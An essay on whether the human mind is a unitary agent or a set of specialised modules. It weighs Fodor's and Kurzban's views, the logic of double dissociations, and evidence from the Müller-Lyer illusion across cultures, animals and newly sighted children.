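# Is the Mind One Agent or a Set of Modules? The Evidence from Illusions and Context Effects

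## One agent or many modules: the question and what could settle it

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. The line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines many times. It is not obvious whether one mind knows the lines are equal and still sees them as different, or whether two parts of the mind disagree.

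Psychologists and philosophers have argued over cases like this since the early 1980s, and the debate extends beyond optical illusions to choice and self-control. Adding an option that nobody wants can change what people choose, and in the evening people break resolutions they made that morning. The psychologist Robert Kurzban concludes from such inconsistencies, in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2011), that a person is not one thing. He describes the mind as many specialised units that evolved by natural selection and do not always work together. If he is right, theories that need a self with consistent beliefs and preferences face a serious problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* set off the modern debate, rejected Kurzban's view in a review for the London Review of Books. Fodor wrote that people are, to a first approximation, rational animals,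 and that there is a self that does the reasoning.

Kurzban opposes the view that treats a person as a unitary agent, a mind with one store of information and one set of preferences, which brings everything relevant to each decision. This view is an idealisation, and Fodor grants that people often reason badly. But it still predicts that a fact the agent has learned should be available whenever it is relevant.

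A module is a mental mechanism that does one kind of job. Most authors add to this definition, and two of the additions need to be distinguished.

A mechanism is functionally specialised if evolution, learning or (for a machine) an engineer shaped it for a particular task. It can still have access to a wide range of information. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban illustrate this with the psychologist Steven Pinker's example of an internet search engine, which does one narrow job but can draw on the entire web.

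An informationally encapsulated mechanism cannot use information that the same mind holds elsewhere. Barrett and Kurzban illustrate this with a 1986 study by Paul Rozin and colleagues, who offered people fudge in the shape of faeces. People knew it was fudge but were still more reluctant to eat it than the same fudge in another shape. Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich objected that people would eat it for a fairly small payment. Barrett and Kurzban answered that nobody would need to be paid if knowing it was fudge had removed the disgust. That seems right, but the result is weak evidence for encapsulation. People might simply dislike eating things of that shape, even if the knowledge that it is fudge were available throughout the mind.

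Fodor treats encapsulation as close to essential to a module, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains. Barrett and Kurzban, like most evolutionary psychologists, define modules by their specialisation. So the claim that the mind consists of modules can be nearly a truism or startling, depending on the definition.

### Three questions

Much of the confusion goes away if we split the dispute into three questions. Does the mind have separable mechanisms, so that one can be disturbed without affecting another? Do those mechanisms share information? Do beliefs and choices belong to the whole person or to the parts?

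These questions can have different answers. A mind could contain a hundred separable mechanisms that all read from the same store, like a hundred search engines on one internet. Fodor held a mixed position. He thought that vision works by encapsulated modules, but that the person believes things. Kurzban could accept most of what Fodor wrote about vision, but they disagree about who does the believing.

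Fodor's main argument on that point is about combining beliefs. Someone who knows that the last train leaves at 11.10, and who sees that it is now 11.20, concludes that the train has gone. If one module holds the timetable and another holds the time, something has to bring the two together, and Fodor calls that something the executive. A defender of modules can reply that one more mechanism does the joining. But a mechanism that can draw a conclusion from any two beliefs begins to look a lot like the single agent that defenders of modules wanted to do without.

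Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think the two camps are mostly talking past each other because they describe the mind at different levels. In the same way, a patient's report of back pain and a doctor's finding of a pinched nerve can both be correct. Fodor's encapsulation, they argue, belongs to the level at which there is a "you" from whom some processes are cut off. One level down there are only mechanisms, each of which takes some inputs and not others. At that level, calling a mechanism encapsulated without specifying from what tells us very little. The useful question is whether a given piece of information, such as a ruler measurement, reaches a given process, such as the one that fixes how long a line looks. Barrett and Kurzban say much the same.

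Their account also makes it harder to argue that beliefs belong to mechanisms rather than to the person. If talk of persons and talk of mechanisms are two descriptions of one thing, then finding the mechanisms doesn't show that there is no person, just as finding the nerve behind a pain doesn't show that there is no pain. Kurzban therefore needs a further argument to get from the claim that the mind has parts to the claim that only the parts have beliefs.

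### Four ways to be inconsistent

Suppose somebody says one thing on Monday and does the opposite on Tuesday. An explanation like Kurzban's is that different systems, with different information, were in control on the two days. At least three other explanations predict the same behaviour.

A single process may give different answers in different settings because the setting is one of its inputs. A context effect is a change in judgement or choice caused by surroundings, wording, timing or the other options while the thing judged stays the same. In Fodor's examples, a person may like wine but not at breakfast, and coffee but not while drinking tea. If *v*(*x*, *c*) is the value of drink *x* in setting *c*, coffee can beat wine at breakfast and lose to it at dinner with only one function *v* and one set of preferences. According to Fodor, Kurzban argues that a mental list of every such combination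 would be endless, and that separate modules which switch on and off would be simpler. Fodor replies that this is no simpler, because each entry on the list would then need its own module.

Barrett and Kurzban write that without a theory predicting which inputs should matter, a difference between contexts "tells us nothing" about whether a specialised system is at work. With such a theory, the difference can be evidence for such a system. This standard is demanding, but it is fair to apply it to the modular theory because Kurzban helped to write it.

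Chance alone can also produce reversals. Suppose a person picks an apple over a pear with probability 0.6 each time, independently of earlier choices. If asked twice, this person will give two different answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, even though the mind is undivided and the setting hasn't changed. A reversal therefore means little until we know how often the same person reverses when asked exactly the same question again.

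The last possibility is that one of the two conflicting states is not a belief. A percept is the visual system's representation of a scene, which can differ from what the person judges to be true. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1982 that percepts do not depend on beliefs. *Intellectualism Refuted* (2014), an online essay, quotes him as saying that one of the two lines goes on looking longer "even when we are quite sure that it is not." On this view, the person with the ruler has one belief, which is true, and a misleading experience. Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, discusses an old theory, going back to Thomas Reid, that perceiving something consists partly in believing it. If that theory is correct, the person does hold contradictory beliefs. The standard objection to it is that people still experience illusions that they recognize as illusions.

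Some of these explanations are easy to test against one another. Asking people again in the same setting measures how much their answers vary by chance. Reminding them of a fact at the moment of choice is more informative. If they change their answer, the fact could reach the process that makes the choice and had merely not come to mind. If they don't, as with the fudge, their behavior doesn't show whether the fact couldn't reach that process or reached it and carried no weight.

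### What a dissociation can show

Researchers usually look for separate mechanisms by testing for dissociations, in which two responses to the same thing, or performance on two tasks, differ. In a single dissociation, something affects one and spares the other. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, use walking and running to show why this is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Many people can walk normally but can hardly run. This doesn't mean that walking and running use different organs, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs.

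In a double dissociation, each of two abilities can be lost while the other is spared. A broken leg stops a person running but not throwing, and a broken arm does the reverse. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) retells the textbook example, which concerns memory. After brain surgery, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in order straight after hearing them. After a head injury, the patient KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words as well as anyone. In the leading model of the 1960s, everything passed through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory, so KF should have had trouble learning the pairs. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice first heard of the case, he called it theoretically impossible. Psychologists then moved towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

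Shallice's analysis, however, requires a crossover, in which patient A beats patient B on task I and B beats A on task II. In an invented example without one, A scores 95 on task I and 70 on task II, while B scores 10 and 30. Each patient does better on a different task, which looks like a double dissociation. But A beats B on both tasks, so the simplest explanation is that both tasks depend on one system, which is more damaged in B.

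Let *r* be how much of the system still works, and let *f*(*r*) and *g*(*r*) be the scores on tasks I and II, neither of which falls as *r* rises. If A beats B on task I, then A has the larger *r*, so A must score at least as high as B on task II. A single system described by *r* alone therefore cannot produce a crossover, in which A does better on one task and B does better on the other.

A system without separate modules can produce a double dissociation if it can be damaged in more than one way. Chater and Ganis worked out how a flip-flop, a small circuit that stores one bit of computer memory, would behave after each of 30 different faults. A working flip-flop can either copy the incoming signal or hold the last value and ignore new input. Five faults abolished only copying, nine abolished only holding, and sixteen abolished both. The usual method would infer a separate component for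 each task, but the circuit consists of seven simple logic gates, and no part of it serves only one task. The proof above does not apply to this circuit because a gate can break in several ways, so no single number *r* can measure the damage.

Chater gives a simpler example in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003). One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns, yet people do not have separate stomachs for the two foods. Davies takes such cases into account and concludes that a double dissociation never proves that there are separate modules, but is evidence whose weight depends on how well the rival explanations do. The cases of HM and KF were strong evidence because there was a specific rival theory, and it implied that a case like KF's could not occur.

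Another worry with healthy people is that the difference may lie in the measures. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares an insensitive measure to a barometer with a sticky needle. The needle stays put when the air pressure changes, so someone who compared it with a better barometer might conclude that there were two kinds of air pressure. Similarly, if a reaction time changes and a verbal rating does not, the rating may just be too coarse to show the change.

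Measurement scales cause a similar problem. Suppose coffee improves alertness, and alertness helps equally on two tests. If people already score 98 per cent on the easier test, coffee will seem to affect only the harder one. In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (2019), Stephens, Matzke and Hayes reanalysed dissociations, which psychologists had taken as signs of separate systems. They used state-trace analysis, which plots one measure against the other and asks whether all the points could lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls. Several well-known dissociations disappeared. Ashby replied in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied* (2019) that they had applied the method wrongly and had produced no evidence for or against multiple systems.

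A double dissociation, in which one measure rises while the other falls, can't be explained by one measure being insensitive. An insensitive measure might fail to change, but it wouldn't change in the opposite direction. Schmidt and colleagues cite experiments in which a brief image is followed by a second one that masks it. With the right stimuli, a longer gap between the two makes the first image influence people's responses more while making it harder for them to identify. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a proof that no single source of information can drive both measures in such a case, provided that neither measure systematically falls as the information increases. But two sources of information need not be two modules, let alone two agents with their own beliefs.

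The person with the ruler fits this scheme fairly well. Measuring the lines changes what the person says about their length but not how long they look. Rubbing out the arrowheads immediately changes how long the lines look, while the person goes on saying that they are equal. Each response can change without the other, which is decent evidence that the look and the judgement are different states with partly different causes. Kurzban would call the look a module's belief and Evans would say it is not a belief at all, but both would have predicted all of these results.

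## The modular theory in evolutionary psychology

When Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind* in 1983, many psychologists and philosophers thought that what people see depends heavily on what they already believe. He later wrote in the London Review of Books that the psychologist Jerome Bruner and the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn had helped spread this idea. Illusions that persist even after people learn about them, like the one with the arrowheads, were an obvious problem for it. Fodor proposed that special-purpose systems handle perception without using most of what the perceiver believes.

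Fodor thought modular systems typically share nine features, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has useful examples. Encapsulation restricts the information a module can draw on, and limited central access restricts how much of its processing is available to the rest of the mind. A listener, for example, becomes aware of what a sentence means but not of the steps of analysis behind it. A module is also domain-specific, dealing with one narrow class of things, such as faces or the grammar of sentences. It is mandatory, so an English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. It is fast, finishing within about half a second by Fodor's standard. Its output is shallow, so vision might deliver the concept of a dog but not of a proton. Finally, it has a fixed place in the brain, a typical way of breaking down and a typical course of development. Some people with brain damage,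 for instance, can no longer recognise faces although their minds otherwise work normally, and language develops in a typical way in small children.

A system can lack some of these and still count as a module. Encapsulation matters most, partly because it explains some of the others. A system that ignores most of what the person knows has little to search, so it can be fast. If it also ignores what the person wants, it will run whether the person likes it or not. Fodor, who later co-wrote *What Darwin Got Wrong*, made an evolutionary argument for encapsulation in a passage that Pietraszewski and Wertz quote. He reasoned that an animal that saw what it wanted or expected to see, instead of what was there, would die out.

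Fodor limited modules to perception and language. He argued that the systems that form beliefs cannot be modules, because anything a person knows might turn out to matter to any question. In principle, a fact about botany could bear on a theory in astronomy. The support for a belief also depends on everything else the person believes, since a good theory is simple and disturbs little of what we already accept. If modules must be encapsulated, with access to only a small part of what the person knows, they can't take these things into account.

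Fodor modelled ordinary thinking on science here, though most of it is less rigorous. His argument needs only the weaker claim that thinking draws on information from many areas, which it plainly does. In *In defense of massive modularity* (2001), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber complained that Fodor had supported modules in perception with experiments but opposed modules in thought mostly with philosophy. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the philosophical argument is wrong. Anyone who holds that the whole mind is modular has to drop encapsulation, at least in Fodor's strict sense, and most evolutionary psychologists did.

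### Modules for thinking and social life

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who did much to found evolutionary psychology, proposed modules for tasks that Fodor would mostly have assigned to the central systems. Their 1992 list, quoted in Egeland's *Making sense of the modularity debate* (2024), includes modules for tool use, child care, sexual attraction and reading emotions. Cosmides also argued for a system that detects cheats. In this work, a module is a mechanism that natural selection shaped to solve a problem our ancestors faced repeatedly, and it has its own cues, procedures and ways of representing things.

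This raises the question of how people can read or drive, since their distant ancestors did neither. Sperber answered by distinguishing the inputs a module evolved to handle from all the inputs that trigger it. A system that evolved to recognise faces, for example, will also respond to other things with enough of the right features. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that driving may use a system that evolved for avoiding collisions, and that reading may use one that evolved for identifying objects such as tools and animals.

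In 1997 Pinker proposed defining modules by what they do with the information they receive, and Barrett and Kurzban agree. They point out that skin, the liver and the eyes are all specialised structures, yet no useful checklist of features covers all three, so there is little reason to expect one for the modules of the mind. In their view, whether a module is fast, automatic or encapsulated depends on its job. In Cognition and Culture's book club on his later book, *The Shape of Thought*, Barrett granted that things were easier when modularity meant encapsulation, but he rated Fodor's version about as likely to be true as the idea that the mind resembles a cube of quartz.

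The drawback of the looser definition is that it makes the modularity of mind nearly a truism, as mentioned earlier. Fodor took it for granted that thinking involves many parts with different functions, and he used "modularity" for a more contentious idea. Barrett and Kurzban accept this drawback, and would rather argue about how particular systems work than about whether they count as modular.

### Why selection might build many mechanisms

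Massive modularity is the thesis that all or nearly all of the mind, including reasoning and decision, consists of modules. The usual argument for it goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection built the human mind.
2. Our ancestors had to solve many recurring problems, such as finding food, avoiding predators and choosing mates.
3. Different problems need different solutions. A rule that picks ripe fruit is no help in working out who one's siblings are.
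4. A mechanism that specialises in one problem solves it faster and more reliably than a general mechanism would.
5. So selection favoured minds with many specialised mechanisms.

The modular theory rests mainly on the claim that specialized mental systems solve problems better than general-purpose ones. Barrett and Kurzban defend this claim by arguing that any evidence fits endlessly many conclusions. A tree 10 metres tall and 100 metres away takes up the same angle in the eye as one 20 metres tall and 200 metres away, as do countless other combinations of height and distance. The image alone therefore can't determine the tree's size, but a system with built-in assumptions about depth can do so quickly. The sentences a child hears also fit many possible grammars, and a learner with no expectations about language might never find the right one.

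None of this requires separate mechanisms. The philosopher Richard Samuels, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, pointed out that a few general-purpose devices could use a library of specialised programs, much as one computer runs both a spreadsheet and a chess program. A defender might answer that the programs are themselves modules, if a module is just something with a specialised function. But this concedes that modules could share information, since programs on one computer can usually open the same files.

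Peter Carruthers, whose 2006 book is the most thorough defence of massive modularity, argues that a mind can't search everything it knows before each decision, so each of its systems must lack access to some of that knowledge. Samuels replied that a system could have access to all of the information and still leave most of it unread. In the same way, someone can find a book in a library without looking at every shelf, even if they are allowed to use them all.

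Carruthers also argues that complex organisms can evolve only if selection can change one part without disturbing the rest. But selection can't easily change the number of lungs alone, because having two depends on the processes that make the body symmetrical. The growth of different brain areas also seems to be linked, so a change that enlarged one might enlarge others.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a general ability. Defenders of modularity reply that modules may share components, so one good component improves performance on many tests. That could be right, but the more the modules share, the less separate they are. Egeland also reports the objection that the mechanisms in our heads need not match the problems our ancestors faced one for one, since a mechanism might help with several problems and a problem might need several mechanisms.

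So there is good reason to expect the mind to have many specialised mechanisms, but much less reason to expect them to be isolated from one another, as Kurzban's conclusions about the self require.

### Contradictions and the press secretary

Kurzban and C. Athena Aktipis drew those conclusions in *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007). They argue that a mechanism with one job takes in only the kinds of information relevant to that job, so what one mechanism represents may never reach another. If it doesn't, the two can represent the same thing in incompatible ways. On this view, the mind is a set of encapsulated systems with no unitary self.

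They add that some of these systems need not be accurate. Barrett and Kurzban had already rejected Fodor's view that the function of mental mechanisms is to produce true beliefs. Natural selection keeps a mechanism because of its effects on survival and reproduction, and true beliefs only sometimes help with those.

In a familiar example, a hiker jumps away from a stick that might be a snake. The hiker doesn't need a false belief to do this. If a bite is 100 times as bad as jumping, it makes sense to jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 100, so the hiker can jump while correctly believing that the thing is probably a stick.

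Persuasion is a better example of how error can be useful. People choose friends and partners partly by what they believe about them, so a person benefits when others' beliefs about them are flattering. Kurzban and Aktipis propose a set of mechanisms, the social cognitive interface, whose function is to influence what others believe about one's traits, abilities and prospects. The claims these mechanisms produce have to be plausible, since a boast doesn't help if no one believes it, but they needn't be accurate or agree with what other systems in the same mind represent.

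In his book, Kurzban compares the part of the mind that talks, and calls itself "I", to a president's press secretary, who explains policy to reporters without making it and may not know the real reasons for it. Ignorance can even help, because a spokesman who hasn't heard about a scandal can deny it sincerely. In Fodor's account of the book, the modules compete to control what the press secretary announces, and the press secretary tries to smooth over their contradictions, usually after the fact and unconvincingly. On this view, self-deception is not a paradox, because one system has accurate information that the talking system lacks, so no single self has to be both deceiver and deceived.

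This is a good explanation of why people give confident but wrong accounts of their own behaviour, but it doesn't follow that they hold contradictory beliefs. A press secretary who hasn't heard the facts lacks a belief, and one who knows the facts and denies them is lying, which a unitary agent can also do. Kurzban needs a case where the system that controls speech sincerely represents something false while an accurate representation elsewhere guides what the person does. To show this, an experimenter would have to find accurate information guiding a person's behaviour while the person sincerely denied it.

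### Does specialisation imply isolation?

The weakest step in the theory is the one from specialised systems to isolated ones, and some of the best arguments against it come from an earlier paper by Kurzban. In 2006 he and Barrett called it misguided to insist that modules be encapsulated. They expected natural selection to favour higher-level systems that combine information from many sources, and they listed reconciling contradictions before acting among the likely functions of these systems. A year later, Kurzban and Aktipis described a mind made of encapsulated systems, in which contradictory information may never be brought together.

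The two papers don't quite contradict each other. Barrett and Kurzban hold that every mechanism is encapsulated with respect to some kinds of information, because it accepts inputs only in certain formats. That does follow from specialisation, but how much information is shut out depends on the mechanism. Barrett and Kurzban count even the basic rule of logic that goes from "if *p* then *q*" and *p* to *q* as domain-specific, because it works only on statements of the right form. By that standard, a mechanism that accepted any two statements and detected when one denied the other would also be a specialised module. A mind with a good module of this kind could be massively modular and still contain few lasting contradictions, at least among the things it can put into statements.

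Even a unitary mind with limited time would miss some contradictions among its beliefs. Someone with 10,000 beliefs has 49,995,000 pairs to compare, and some contradictions arise only among three or more beliefs. Contradictions therefore favour Kurzban's view only if they persist after the person has noticed them. The fudge and arrowhead examples both seem to meet this condition, though it isn't clear in either case that both conflicting states are beliefs.

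### How modules could work together

Fodor raised a different difficulty in 2000. If the mind had one module for triangles and another for squares, some mechanism would have to send each shape to the right module. That mechanism would have to handle both shapes, so it would be less specialised than either module. A mind therefore seems to need something more general than its specialised modules.

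Barrett answers that modules might work like enzymes. The enzymes in a cell share one pool of molecules, and each binds only those that fit its recognition site, so the cell doesn't need a separate mechanism to sort them. In the same way, light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, but the eyes respond only to light and the ears only to sound.

This solves Fodor's problem, but it weakens Kurzban's argument. Enzymes can each bind to the right molecules only because they all have access to the same pool. If modules post their results in a shared workspace, any module with the right input conditions can use another's results. That makes it harder to explain why two modules would keep contradicting each other. Kurzban could say that some results never reach the workspace, or that no module there can use them. Either might be true, but he would need evidence about the modules concerned,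 because the fact that they are specialised isn't enough to show it.

Critics have also doubted that specialised systems can combine information from different sources. In the McGurk effect, people who hear the sound "ba" while watching a mouth form "ga" tend to hear "da". Some psychologists took such effects as evidence against modules, because sight changes what people hear. Barrett and Kurzban usually ask whether a theory of the system's function predicts the input. A theory of speech perception plausibly predicts this one, since lip movements would be useful to a system for understanding speech in noisy places.

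Thought has to combine information from different subjects as well as from different senses. Carruthers suggests that language does this, because one sentence can join concepts from any subject. In a comment on Kurzban's *Modularity and decision making* (2011), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested that some modules may take other mental representations on any subject as inputs and do one particular thing with them, such as reasoning or working out what a speaker means. Kurzban agreed and said that he would revise the paper. But a module that can take in beliefs on any subject does much of what Fodor wanted a central system to do. The main remaining difference is that there may be several of these modules and none of them controls the others.

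If no module is in charge, something else must determine which one acts. In Kurzban's paper, the cues in a situation control which system handles the decision. Sperber, in another comment, added that modules compete for the brain's limited resources. He gave the example of people who concentrate on counting passes in a video of a ball game and don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. In danger, the abilities used for fighting and running may compete, and an emotion such as fear may favour one and inhibit the other.

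This idea also matters for how psychologists test for modules. DeSteno and colleagues (2002) found that holding a long string of digits in memory changed people's judgements of how jealous various situations would make them. They concluded that the judgements weren't automatic and so didn't come from an evolved jealousy module. Barrett and Kurzban objected that the memory task might use something the jealousy system also needs. By DeSteno's reasoning, they said, people's failure to notice a gorilla while attending to something else would show that vision isn't modular either. The objection seems right, but it means that such experiments can't do much to support a jealousy module either.

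Competition between systems lets the theory explain decisions without a central decider. But competition alone doesn't distinguish many agents from one. Suppose each system supports one action with a certain strength, and the action with the strongest support is chosen. A single agent who valued each action at that strength, and always chose the most valuable one, would make the same choices. Conflict before a decision is therefore not evidence for separate agents. That evidence would have to come from which information each system uses or fails to use.

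### Two descriptions of one mind

Pietraszewski and Wertz attribute the quarrel over modules to a confusion between levels of description. They distinguish three levels, adapted from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the vision scientist David Marr. The intentional level describes the person, the functional level describes mechanisms, and the implementational level, below both, describes cells and chemistry.

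Pietraszewski and Wertz see the confusion in an exchange about novel problems. Chiappe and Gardner criticized Barrett and Kurzban's view, arguing that people can't always count on a new problem fitting an old module, and that sometimes "we actually have to think about a problem". Barrett and Kurzban answered that the systems behind slow, effortful thinking evolved too. Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that Chiappe and Gardner separate the thinking "we" from the mechanisms, when at the functional level the "we" consists of mechanisms as well.

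Pietraszewski and Wertz's complaint about encapsulation has the same source. Fodor's definition distinguishes some systems from others only if a system could in principle have access to everything the organism knows, and no mechanism has such access. Physiologists don't define gas exchange in the lungs by its lack of access to everything else in the body. Massive modularity sounds alarming if the modules are Fodor's, because the mind would then consist of isolated units with no agent to connect them. Pietraszewski and Wertz think massive modularity follows directly from natural selection if modules are just functional mechanisms. They advise evolutionary psychologists to give up the word "modularity".

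Egeland disputes both halves of this. He shows that many people on both sides, including several whom Pietraszewski and Wertz cite, mean by a module a mechanism that handles a narrow range of content. That idea makes sense without a central agent, so the two sides can disagree about it at the same level. Nor does massive modularity in this sense follow from natural selection. The Price equation, a basic result in evolutionary theory, gives the change in the average value of a trait as

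Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

in a simplified form that leaves out imperfect inheritance. Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is its fitness, and a bar marks an average. If faster runners have more offspring, the covariance is positive and average speed rises. Nothing in the equation determines whether the mind behind the running has ten mechanisms or ten thousand, or how narrow they are.

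Egeland also mentions a reading of Fodor on which the two camps never talked past each other. On this reading, Fodor was asking whether any account in terms of mechanisms could explain thinking that draws on everything a person knows. That question is about the functional level, and Barrett's enzyme model is an attempt to answer it. Egeland seems right that real disagreements remain even after the levels are distinguished. One is about how narrow the mechanisms are, which experiments will have to settle.

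Egeland's objections, however, don't refute Pietraszewski and Wertz's point about the self. A list of mechanisms can't show that there is no person, just as finding a pinched nerve can't show that there is no back pain. Pietraszewski and Wertz also hold that mechanisms produce the experience of being a single "you", which explains the experience without showing it to be a mistake. If Kurzban claims only that the functional level contains no self, his claim is true but didn't need experiments to establish it.

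A stronger version of his claim survives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett's levels are better understood as strategies for prediction and explanation, and a strategy can fail. Treating someone as a single believer usually works very well. If you know that a friend wants to catch a train and believes it leaves at 11.10, you can guess where the friend will be at 11.05. If there were cases where this regularly failed and crediting the person with two sets of beliefs gave better predictions, Kurzban would have found something wrong with the idea of a single self at the level where it belongs. Perceptual illusions have long been the favourite candidates, because the person knows one thing and goes on seeing another.

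## The Müller-Lyer illusion: knowing the lines are equal and seeing them differ

Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German sociologist, published the arrowhead illusion in 1889. Experimenters measure its strength by lengthening the line with ordinary arrowheads, which looks shorter, until people are equally likely to pick either line as the longer one. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, express this point of subjective equality as a percentage. A score of 19 per cent means that a line of 119 millimetres with ordinary arrowheads looks as long as a line of 100 millimetres with reversed ones, and a score of zero means no illusion.

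The score depends on the drawing as well as on the viewer. American adults scored 19 per cent in a large study from the 1960s, but the researchers had left gaps between the lines and the arrowheads so that nobody would include the arrowheads in the length. The gaps weaken the illusion slightly. Suzuki and Arashida got 28 per cent with a different version in 1992.

### Why the lines look unequal

The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed in 1963 that the visual system treats the drawing as a scene with depth. Reversed arrowheads resemble the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the ceiling and floor, while ordinary arrowheads resemble the near edge of a building seen from outside. The length of an object is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it takes up in the eye. The two lines take up the same angle, so if vision treats one as 1.2 times as far away, that line will look 1.2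 times as long.

Müller-Lyer thought that people's impression of the line includes its surroundings. Suppose a line is 100 millimetres long and its reversed arrowheads stick out 20 millimetres past each end, so the whole figure measures 140. If the apparent length is a weighted average, 85 per cent the line and 15 per cent the whole figure, the line will look 106 millimetres long. A line of the same length with ordinary arrowheads will look 100 millimetres long, because those arrowheads don't stick out past its ends.

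In 2005, Howe and Purves tried a third approach, using a laser scanner to record the distance of every point in photographs of grass, trees and gentle slopes, with few or no man-made objects. They looked for places where the image matched the lines and arrowheads of the illusion, and checked the real size of whatever had produced the match. Images with reversed arrowheads tended to come from longer things. The tendency was no stronger when they added scenes with buildings.

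Gregory's explanation can't be complete. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) points out that the illusion survives when semicircles replace the arrowheads, and even when the whole figure consists of nine dots. It also works by touch. When Suzuki and Arashida had blindfolded people trace the figure in raised ridges with a finger, the illusion's score was 30 per cent, almost the same as for sight. Later work found that people who are more prone to the illusion by sight are also more prone to it by touch. A corner projects an arrowhead shape onto the eye but not onto a fingertip. Averaging explains the touch results better, though many researchers now suspect that several mechanisms contribute.

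### From the illusion to the divided mind

The argument for a modular mind goes from the illusion to the self as follows:

1. Learning that the lines are equal does not change how long they look.
2. So the visual system cannot use what the person knows. It is encapsulated.
3. So one mind holds two contradictory beliefs, one in the visual system and one elsewhere.

Fodor argued only for the first two claims. In 1984 he observed that everybody who reads popular psychology knows about the illusion, and he asked, "Why isn't perception penetrated by THAT piece of background theory?" He was denying what philosophers call cognitive penetration, a change in perception caused directly by what the perceiver believes or wants. Kurzban uses the illusion too, but his conclusion about the self also depends on the third claim.

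### Does knowledge change the look?

Learning from a ruler that the two Müller-Lyer lines are equal does not make them look equal. McCauley and Henrich reject many of the conclusions Fodor drew from the illusion, but they know of no evidence that believing the lines are equal changes how they look. Understanding why the illusion occurs doesn't make them look equal either.

*When stripes in clothes deceive* (Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for another illusion. It found that a dress with horizontal stripes looks thinner than an identical plain one, although many people believe that such stripes make the wearer look wider. Among people who believed this, the strength of the belief had no significant relation to how wide the dress looked. Among those who believed that stripes make people look thinner, a stronger belief went with a thinner-looking dress. It seems likely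 that some people had noticed the effect and formed their belief from it, while others had picked up folklore. Belief could instead have affected perception, but it would be odd for this to work in only one direction. People with stronger beliefs in the widening effect also tended to believe more popular myths about the brain, which fits the first explanation.

McCauley and Henrich's objection to Fodor concerns slower changes. They distinguish synchronic penetration, in which a new belief or experience changes perception within seconds, from diachronic penetration, which takes weeks or years. Perception does change slowly in some cases. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down are disoriented at first, but see more or less normally after a couple of weeks. Fodor replied that he would expect this exception, because vision has to stay aligned with movement as the body grows. McCauley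 and Henrich wanted a case he couldn't set aside so easily, and thought they had found one in the Müller-Lyer illusion, his favourite example.

Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested nearly 2,000 people in more than a dozen societies, in a study published in full in 1966. The illusion was strongest among adults in Evanston, Illinois, for whom one line had to be 19 per cent longer than the other before the two looked equal. The figure was 1 per cent for the San, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, and zero for Suku children in the Congo. Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among square rooms and sharp corners learn to interpret angles as signs of depth.

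Children's scores in each society closely matched the adults' (*r* = 0.81), so McCauley and Henrich concluded that most of the effect happens before age 11. They also noted that men in several of these societies had spent much more time than women in towns and mines, yet men and women had similar scores. That would make sense if only childhood surroundings mattered.

### Where does the illusion come from?

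Amir and Firestone think this account is almost certainly wrong. They give five lines of evidence that the illusion doesn't depend on a particular culture. Three were covered above: the illusion occurs without straight lines, it occurs by touch, and scenes without buildings contain the regularities that would produce it.

Santacà and Agrillo rewarded guppies for swimming to the longer of two lines, then showed them the Müller-Lyer illusion. The fish swam to the line with reversed arrowheads, and control tests ruled out a preference for the arrowheads themselves or for the larger figure. These guppies had grown up in a tank with only gravel and plants. Pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons show the illusion too, though a study of dogs found no sign of it. Results for individual animals can be less consistent. Pepperberg, Vicinay and Cavanagh (2008), in *Processing of the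 Müller-Lyer illusion by a Grey parrot*, asked a parrot called Alex which coloured line was bigger, and his answers matched the usual illusion in 32 of 50 tests.

Gandhi and colleagues tested nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind with dense cataracts since early infancy. The tests took place shortly after the children took off the eyepatches they had worn for 48 hours after surgery. In every version of the figure, every child chose the line with reversed arrowheads as the longer one. If the children had been guessing, the chance that all nine would favour the illusion on any given figure would have been 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512.

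Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure crude and the children's early visual history uncertain. But nine children are enough to refute the claim that nobody sees the illusion without years of looking at corners. The objection about early sight is more serious, because some of the children could probably tell light from dark. Amir and Firestone answer that this is far less visual experience than the carpentry theory requires, and that people blind from birth feel the illusion by touch at least as strongly as sighted people do. Gregory, however, found illusions like this one largely absent in a man who regained his sight after about fifty years of blindness. But he studied only that one patient, who had been blind for much longer than the children.

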